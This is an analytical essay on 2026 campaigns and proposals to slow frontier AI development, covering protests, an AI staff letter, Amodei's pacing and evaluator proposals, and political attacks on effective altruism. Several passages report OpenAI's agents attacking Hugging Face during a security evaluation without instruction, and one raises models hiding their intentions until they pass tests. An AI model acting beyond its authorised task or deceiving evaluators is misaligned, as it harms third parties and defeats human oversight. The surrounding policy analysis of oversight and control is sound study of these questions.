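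The organisers' model was the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s, which Lovely also recommends learning from in *Freeze AI!* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* recalls that a million people filled Central Park in June 1982 and credits them with moving Washington and Moscow away from nuclear war. The American government never adopted the freeze. It did sign a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, but historians still argue over how much the marchers contributed. The marchers wanted both superpowers to stop together, whereas the students asked for a national freeze.

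Critics say that effective altruists are behind Irreplaceable. The fullest version of the charge is in Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, from a news site that covers cryptocurrency. The evidence for it is uneven:

- **Staff.** Protos cites The Atlantic's finding that Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Irreplaceable, also works for the Center for AI Safety. That centre has received grants from Coefficient Giving. Other staff are veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org.
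- **Origins.** The founder of an AI safety fellowship told effective altruists on 27 August that Irreplaceable had come out of the Center for AI Safety. This is one person's description, though it was a friendly one, and he or she had no obvious reason to invent it.
- **Funding.** Irreplaceable names an Education Fund and an Action Fund but no donors. Nobody has published evidence that Coefficient Giving or any other effective altruist funder pays for it.
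- **Motive.** Protos quotes no document to support its suggestion that the campaign exists to advance an effective altruist agenda. An unnamed sceptic called it "astroturfing", which means passing off a sponsor's campaign as a popular one.

Unions and political parties also pay organisers, so the organisers' pay of $2,000 a week, which Protos emphasises, proves little. The walkout's eighteen partner groups, including National Nurses United and Women's March, had their own members and grievances. Students were also protesting before Irreplaceable existed. On 10 August more than 30 of them, worried about jobs and drinking water, rallied at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, and police arrested several (Common Dreams, 2026).

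An AI safety group would have an obvious reason to help such a campaign. Transformer argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. But Irreplaceable's timetable would be odd if it were based on fear of extinction. In *Our Plan*, the group proposes to spend 2027 assembling a coalition and aims to have binding federal rules by 1 January 2030, which is about when Jacob Coxon, whom it quotes on its website, fears that everyone could be dead.

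## Pacing the Frontier: AI company staff and chief executives ask for a slowdown

In 2026, some people who build AI also asked for a slower pace. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation without being told to. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a letter about the speed of progress. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the industry of recklessness. On 12 September, three days before Sanders and Bannon spoke in Washington, Dario Amodei published an essay asking all the leading companies to slow down.

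### What the staff letter asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control the results. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The employees asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

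Granting that request would not slow any training run, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter had asked every developer to stop immediately. The employees wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but did not say when, for how long or on what evidence. They made no promises on behalf of their companies. The tools might include a way to check how much computing power a rival devotes to automated research, or a legal forum where competitors could agree on a limit.

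Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording won signatures. He explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that people could sign without believing it was time to slow down, and without taking any view on extinction. The signatories' comments support his view. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. His colleague Leo Gao described a "deadly race" that companies must slow together to survive. The number of signatures therefore measures support for preparing to slow down, and an unknown share of signatories wanted to slow down immediately.

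By 29 July, 1,224 people had signed. Mowshowitz reproduces a tally from the previous evening that compares the signatures from three companies with the number of employees each had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but senior researchers were far more likely to sign than the average employee. Amodei and four of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind also signed. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI wrote only that the world might need to pace AI at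 some point. Opponents later claimed that effective altruists had organised the letter.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning*. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had recently left, complaining that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports.

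Coxon's warning spread well beyond the industry, and the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers posted about it. The journalist Jasmine Sun argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that it reached a public already angry about data centres. She adds that many on the left had distrusted AI safety researchers, seeing them as members of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of what Coxon said. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet know how to align a superintelligence. But Hubinger was still an Anthropic employee when he said this, and the two men could agree on how great the danger was while disagreeing about whether a researcher frightened by it should stay.

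Scott Alexander and Vitalik Buterin argued over that question in November. In *Against SURA*, Alexander opposed the advice to "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which is roughly what Coxon had done. He wanted to keep a fallback in case coordination fails. The more careful companies would get as far ahead as possible, build dangerous AI first, and use their lead to make it safer before releasing it at the last moment. Buterin (2026) replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to the same plan as the nationalists' one for American dominance, because both sides say they are the good guys and must therefore accelerate. The plans differ in what the winner would do with its lead, but nobody outside the company could be sure of that until it had won.

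### Amodei's reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. He wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither reason requires longtermism, since the people he feared would be harmed are already alive.

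He defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, and having outsiders confirm that the company has done so. Training and technical progress would continue. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The EA Forum essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the underlying point that safety research takes time even if AI systems do most of it. Faster automated research therefore helps only if companies leave enough time for it before building the next model.

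Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so he compared studying them for this purpose to learning human psychology from bacteria. Nora Belrose had made a similar argument against a pause in 2023. Amodei wrote that current models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

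But David Manheim's 2023 warning about starting negotiations too late applies here. If a dangerous swarm could be six to twelve months away, as Amodei fears, the staff's request to prepare the tools in advance would have been more useful in 2023 than Amodei acknowledges.

### Evaluators, companies and governments

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as internal risk teams. They could check how a company trains a model as well as what the finished model does. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Anthropic committed to this step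 without waiting for anyone else.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree to, so they would need the government's help with some of this. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) ranks possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest. Governments could start by forbidding a few dangerous uses, then test models for acute risks, create a global standards body and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A limit on the overall rate of AI progress would be much harder to agree on, because a country that secretly broke it could gain so much. Amodei wanted any agreement to be either strongly verified or narrow enough that cheating would not give one side a decisive military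 advantage.

### How much time the American lead allows

Until China agrees to slow down too, Amodei would let American companies slow only as far as their lead allows. He thinks a Chinese project overtaking them would be a serious security risk, so he wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and prevent "distillation" (training a cheaper model on the answers of someone else's better one). He thinks these measures could widen the lead over three to five years.

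This condition is hard to reconcile with the time he wants. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports in *China’s AI runs on American chips* that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. A lead of that size would not cover an extra year, let alone two, if Chinese developers kept up their current pace.

But they might not keep it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies benefit from following close behind American ones. They learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked and sometimes obtain American chips. Without this help, they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that America would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited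 computing power or automated research.

The same analysis distinguishes slower development from later release. If a company keeps building but holds each model back for six more months, its Chinese rivals must wait six months longer to learn from it, and the true gap may widen. But AI inside the company would improve as fast as before. The delay protects the public from a dangerous product but does nothing about Amodei's first fear, that AI systems will improve one another too quickly for people to follow.

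Neither government welcomed the proposal. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. But later in September, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November.

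### The other chief executives

Within hours, Sam Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and reposted a July interview in which he had proposed that competitors examine one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. He connected it to his own plan for an industry standards body, which would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

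Only Altman accepted a specific new duty for his company. Musk's interview and Hassabis's plan both predated the essay, and either man could support Amodei in general terms without delaying a model. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund later offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping companies inspect each other, an idea close to Musk's, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*.

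Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, was the bluntest opponent of a slowdown. In The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end in 2030* (2026), he says the industry should go "as fast as we can" and argues against new regulation, though he would not ship unsafe products. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that weeks earlier he had said companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible if each company decides for itself whether it has lost control.

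Mark Zuckerberg argued more fully for leaving the decision to each company. According to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate*, he said customers would avoid agents that ignored their instructions and that companies were liable for the harm their systems caused. He supported independent evaluators. He also said Meta had committed most of its computing power to products for people, not to "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and invited other companies to do the same.

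Zuckerberg's argument has the same weakness as Guillaume Verdon's case for market safety, because Hugging Face was not a customer choosing among OpenAI's agents. But his promise about computing power addresses Amodei's main worry more directly than Musk's three words of support. If Meta keeps that promise, it may do less to speed up AI self-improvement than some companies whose leaders endorsed a coordinated slowdown, which Zuckerberg opposed.

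### A speed limit compared with a pause

On 30 November, Amodei turned his proposal into five principles for American law. Three would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two address speed by limiting recursive self-improvement and slowing the most capable models.

On AI self-improvement, he suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to help develop later ones. A government agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. A company that trains such a model every four months would have to keep its newest model out of most research half to three quarters of the time, although its engineers could keep using the previous one. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction without shutting down the reactor.

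His preferred rule for the most capable models would forbid training or deploying one that reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards. In effect, this is the conditional pause that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026:

| | PauseAI's demand | Anthropic's policy of 2023 | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything goes wrong | Development of the most powerful systems stops | Development continues | Development continues at a limited speed |
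| What a company must show | That it meets binding international standards, before it resumes | That its safeguards match its models, or it stops | That its safeguards match its models, or a regulator stops it |
| Who enforces it | Governments, by international agreement | The company | The American government at first |

Amodei's change of approach is consistent, because a law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals and so remove much of the company's stated reason for dropping the promise. The change was gradual. In June, Anthropic had offered to slow down only if all its rivals did, but by November it was delaying some work regardless of what they did.

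PauseAI differs from Amodei mainly in wanting companies to stop until governments agree on standards, whereas his proposal would let them continue until a regulator finds a reason to stop them. His rule would prevent the same disasters with less delay if tests can detect danger reliably, but only PauseAI's rule would help if a model can hide its intentions until it has passed them.

Amodei gives three reasons for still rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason would not apply to the international pause that PauseAI wants, if inspectors could verify it. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The essay contains no answer, so it is unclear how much of Amodei's opposition would remain if China agreed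 to stop.

Limiting the pace of AI development also requires a way to measure it. In *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admits that companies calculate it differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenAI published scores for its base models, which have not yet had the later training that can turn them into capable agents. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its agents kept improving.

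### The charge of self-interest

When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone should go. A speed limit that applies to every company tends to keep them in the same order.

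A slowdown could also let AI companies earn more by selling the models they already have. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, the software executive Maya Mikhailov points out that training new models costs billions of dollars, while most business customers do not use the best existing ones. She adds that new regulation would burden cheaper rivals, especially Chinese companies and those that release open models. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, complains that rules for frontier companies would favour those with large legal teams. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also thinks Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to switch AI off.

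Some of Amodei's requests fit the charge badly. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits just for following the federal rules. A firm that wanted to avoid legal trouble would ask for the opposite on both points. The speed limits would also not apply to many start-ups, because they cover only the most powerful new models. Apart from the leaders, they would most affect companies trying to catch up, such as Meta and xAI, which have plenty of lawyers to handle the rules.

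UA.News summarises another reply, from the economist Alex Tabarrok. He says companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing loudly and publicly about AI regulation. His argument applies less well to how bills are drafted. In October, somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill's effect on state laws.

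Mikhailov's point about cheaper rivals is harder to answer, because restrictions on chips and distillation would hurt Chinese companies that undercut Anthropic's prices. Amodei's safety argument also depends on those restrictions, since a longer American lead allows a longer slowdown. His support for them is therefore not evidence of whether profit or safety matters more to him. Self-interest explains the staff letter less well than it explains Amodei's position. Employees with shares might gain from a slowdown that protected their company, but the tools they asked for could equally restrict it.

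### What the companies had done by December

On 29 September, Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four kinds of oversight: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It does not limit the pace of AI development, which is probably why Huang and Zuckerberg could sign it alongside Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

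The companies' own measures varied widely:

| Company | Steps towards safety or a slower pace | New products after 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began work with embedded evaluators; put off pretraining its next model from November to January; keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days; held back general release of some newer models | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 by 7 October; Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
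| OpenAI | Had paused some training for two weeks in August and put its largest planned run on hold; later admitted some embedded evaluators | GPT-6 for ChatGPT users from 7 October; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November |
| Google | Signed the accord | Four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| Meta | Signed the accord; says most of its computing power goes to products | |
| xAI | Signed the accord | |

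(The last column lists only major releases and is not complete.)

Anthropic did the most after September. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. It fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. But it continued smaller research projects during the delay, which will let it recover some of the lost time.

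The promise of employee-like access has already shrunk. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators access but withheld some things, because full access would expose trade secrets. Yet outsiders are supposed to rely on evaluators to learn whether a company really slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it begin. The delay is probably real, since Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to start pretraining.

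Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is hard to interpret and does not prove that caution is profitable. It does at least suggest that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much.

OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman answered Amodei's November essay within hours. They proposed a flexible limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

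AI progress showed no public sign of slowing by early December. OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*. The evaluation group METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself.

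At that speed, a six-week delay is small. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year, it would make as much in the other 46 as it did in 92 weeks at the old rate. The delay may matter more than this suggests if the company uses it to fix something that would have been harder to fix later. Its effect on the pace of new models could not have appeared yet, because a model that starts pretraining in January will not reach customers until 2027.

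## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

Dario Amodei's call on 12 September 2026 to slow AI made effective altruism a political target. Within three days, Donald Trump called fear of AI a hoax and the Pentagon denounced effective altruism by name. Officials and their allies claimed that effective altruists fund much of AI safety, coordinated the calls for a slowdown, control Anthropic, created the public's fear of AI and want to stop the technology altogether. The claim about funding is largely true, but the others mix real connections with guesses about motive.

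### From Hegseth's statement to the memo

Some of the attacks came before the September campaign. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth joined the campaign on 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. His statement, reproduced in Peacock's *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026), accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military. Many people who have never heard of effective altruism also object to mass surveillance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff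 With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that the Pentagon's top technology official called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", and that Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools. Anthropic replied that no intimidation would change its position.

In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) quotes Hegseth alongside the officials who spoke in September, but Hegseth had spoken almost seven months earlier.

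On 14 September Trump wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The same day he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax". The office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

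The memo surfaced the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report for Axios that it was circulating inside the White House. A political adviser to Trump who does not work there, and whom they do not name, wrote it. Khaleej Times and others have called it a "White House memo", which overstates its official standing.

The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans. A passage on "the Anthropic knot" covers Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried. That same week, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), Amodei and Sam Altman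 told the United Nations Security Council that no state or company could manage AI's risks alone. Their statements must have helped those who call the movement "globalist".

The adviser's claim has some basis, since most effective altruists do give a foreigner's life the same weight as a fellow citizen's, and many take the suffering of shrimp seriously. But giving lives equal weight doesn't mean giving foreigners priority. GiveWell's donors buy bednets for Nigeria because a dollar saves more lives there, not because they value Nigerians above Americans. The memo also places Amodei at the foundation of the movement, but he was an early pledger and a friend of one of its founders.

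### The money behind AI safety

Effective altruists do fund much of the AI safety field. By one count, Coefficient Giving alone supplied about 70% of its grants in 2025. Sacks took his $1 billion figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. She traced much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, and concluded that the movement was "top down" rather than grassroots.

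Her total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, whereas Sacks described a publicity campaign. Most of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money goes to technical research, security and training. Sacks said "propaganda money" had worked, citing polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But China and America differ in press freedom, economic growth and much else, so the gap cannot show what effect the grants had.

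Larger figures have followed. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan report from Bull Moose Project, describes a "pipeline" of $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion promised. The second figure matches Transformer's estimate of what Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away when the company was worth $380 billion. More than 85% of the total therefore appears to be money that nobody has yet given, and Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges revocable.

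### The Stanford Review's case for coordination

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, has made the fullest case that effective altruists planned the calls for a slowdown. It alleges a "premeditated effort" that exploited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the staff letter of July and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Most of its evidence consists of jobs, grants and friendships:

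| Event in 2026 | What the Review documents | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Anthropic ranks first or second among contributors to both sponsors, one from each party | Contributions helped to produce the bills |
| Staff letter, 28 July | Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. One of Guidelight's leaders had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, and Encode takes money from Jaan Tallinn's fund | Effective altruists used the signatories |
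| Independent report on the attack, 26 August | Its authors, at METR and Redwood Research, have long-standing ties to the movement | The report prepared the ground for what came next |
| Coxon's resignation, early September | The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before he posted, and Encode's general counsel was among the first to share the post | Others planned a media campaign with him |
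| Amodei's essay, 12 September | It came within days of Coxon's resignation | It was the last step of the plan |

The timing of Coxon's interview is the best evidence in the investigation. He must have spoken to the Journal before he posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, so a quick repost by Encode's lawyer suggests that somebody had told the lawyer to look, though the lawyer could also have found the post through the Journal's story. Coxon evidently planned his publicity, as people who resign in protest often do. It doesn't follow that anyone planned it with Amodei, whose company Coxon was accusing of gambling with people's lives shortly before it sold shares to the public.

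Several of the Review's connections are weak or wrong. It treats an account on the EA Forum as a sign of membership, though anybody can open one. It counts a former job at the Roots of Progress Institute as a connection, though the institute promotes technological progress. It names Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark runs. It describes Anthropic as the main funder of Public First, but the company's known gift was at most a quarter of what the group had raised by the end of June. It presents the staff letter as a demand to slow AI down, but the signatories had asked for the means to do so if necessary.

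Above all, the Review cites no message, meeting or instruction that shows a plan covering all these events. People who had feared for years that AI agents would escape control had good reason to react quickly when some did. Their reactions would have come in much the same order without a plan. The Review does establish that people from one small community helped to organise the letter, investigated the attack and spread Coxon's warning. This is ordinary political organising, though readers may still want to know about it.

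### Control of Anthropic

Effective altruists were prominent among Anthropic's founders, first investors and early staff, but the company plays this down. Amanda Askell, who helps write Claude's principles, has called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization", and Daniela Amodei has said she doesn't identify with the term.

Effective altruism's influence on Anthropic's founding does not mean the movement controls the company now. It comes closest to control through its links to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose directors. But nobody has shown that the trustees follow the movement's instructions, and the movement has no leader who could issue any. Anthropic has also disappointed many people who share its founders' fears, most obviously in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

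### Where the fear comes from

The mathematician Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that machines might escape human control, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence before effective altruism had a name. But the movement helped make the subject respectable. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended its New York conference in October, told AFP that without these pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously".

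Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. That was a fair answer to Sacks in 2025, but it is less complete now that 63% of Americans in a Politico poll cited by Forlini saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

What AI systems can do is a simpler explanation for the recent alarm than grants are. Trump's own aides became frightened in the spring, when they realised that Anthropic's Mythos model could help people launch cyberattacks. One senior official called it a "red flashing light", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared for the banking system.

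More than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, have gone further than his aides by signing a letter from the group Humans First that called on him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* looks for the origins of this campaign among effective altruists and quotes a claim that the movement hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". It may have, since lobbying groups routinely hire people the governing party trusts. But hiring lobbyists wouldn't explain why Bannon, who talks about jobs and religion, wants AI to slow down.

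### Whether they want to stop AI

Some effective altruists want to halt AI, including most of those who voted in the small 2025 forum poll, but the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), does not. It declined to explore a pause in 2023, and a spokesperson later told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential to accelerate science". Amodei also still rejects a pause. Sacks and Michael have therefore mistaken the aim of the movement's poorest campaigners for that of its richest donors.

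### Influence without election

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir and an ally of Trump, made a more serious argument. According to ABC Color, he compared AI safety advocates with the Leninist vanguard, saying that they claim to know humanity's probable course much as the Leninists claimed to know the inevitable course of history. Both conclude, he wrote, that a small enlightened group must restrict everyone else for their own good.

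Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's grants train people who later work in company safety teams and government institutes, pay for some of the tests officials use to judge AI models, and support journalism about the field. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reports that Open Philanthropy also gave $25 million to RAND, a research organisation that helped to shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Even if nobody conspires, a mistaken assumption that all these people share could pass from a grant to a paper, then to a test and a regulation, without review by anyone whose job is to challenge it.

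Effective altruists are also unrepresentative of the public, and voters cannot remove them. In the 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% leaned left, about 69% were male, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.

The comparison with Lenin fails here, however, because voters can remove the politicians AI safety groups lobby. Lenin's party seized power and suppressed its opponents, whereas Governor Newsom vetoed the AI safety groups' bill. The technology executives on the other side have no electoral mandate either, and they can phone the president. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife have given $25 million to Trump's political operation, Hindustan Times reports. The concentration of AI safety money can still do harm. Public funding for independent testing would reduce that concentration and make officials less dependent on what the companies tell them.

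### The movement's replies

Peter Singer first took the Pentagon's post for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (Singer), a column whose title means "Trump's mistaken war on effective altruism", he writes that the memo exaggerates his importance and brings up his most controversial views on unrelated subjects. He says he has never been an AI doomer and has often complained that effective altruists focus too much on extinction. But he wants governments to control AI because he no longer considers its dangers remote.

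Singer also cites the 2024 survey of effective altruists, but misreads it. He writes that 61% of respondents would spend the movement's resources on present suffering and 35% on long-term causes. Those figures are actually the average shares of the resources that respondents gave to each. The correct reading supports his argument at least as much, since it means the typical member wanted to support both.

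Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that the attacks were a chance to explain them. He insists that effective altruism is wider than AI, a point he had already made when he took over the centre. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, he wrote that "EA is not AI safety; EA is not longtermism".

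Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if its story sometimes goes untold. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the movement is a cult, and so is Adelstein's joke that he would like to see the cult that saves 50,000 lives a year. Hoeijmakers's point is a weaker answer to Sankar, because a leaderless movement can still depend heavily on one funder.

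Hostility to effective altruism also extends beyond Trump's party. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Axios that the movement's beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

### A divided White House

While officials mocked AI safety in public, some of Trump's closest aides were working for more oversight. In May, Trump was about to sign an order that would have put new models through an extended government review. Sacks, who had by then moved to a White House advisory council, talked him out of it in a last-minute call. This surprised and annoyed Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff. They later persuaded Trump to sign a weaker version, which set up a voluntary system for officials to examine powerful models before release.

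Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, kept pushing, and senior officials met almost daily to discuss possible safeguards. Some in the administration privately looked into whether Sacks's investments gave him a reason to block regulation. His venture firm had sold some of its AI holdings but kept others.

The industry was divided too. Demis Hassabis had proposed a standards body that AI companies would pay for, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Mark Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk separately told Trump that the body might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Trump didn't go ahead with it. Vice President JD Vance worried about attacks on water and power utilities, but he also found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation, which felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He suspected the companies of protecting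 their own position, a different charge from Michael's about ideology.

### The accord and what followed

On 29 September, two weeks after the hoax remarks, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House accord, a voluntary promise of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

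Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Earlier that day Trump had said he would "never stifle" AI. But he had accepted that companies need outside checks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is a hoax.

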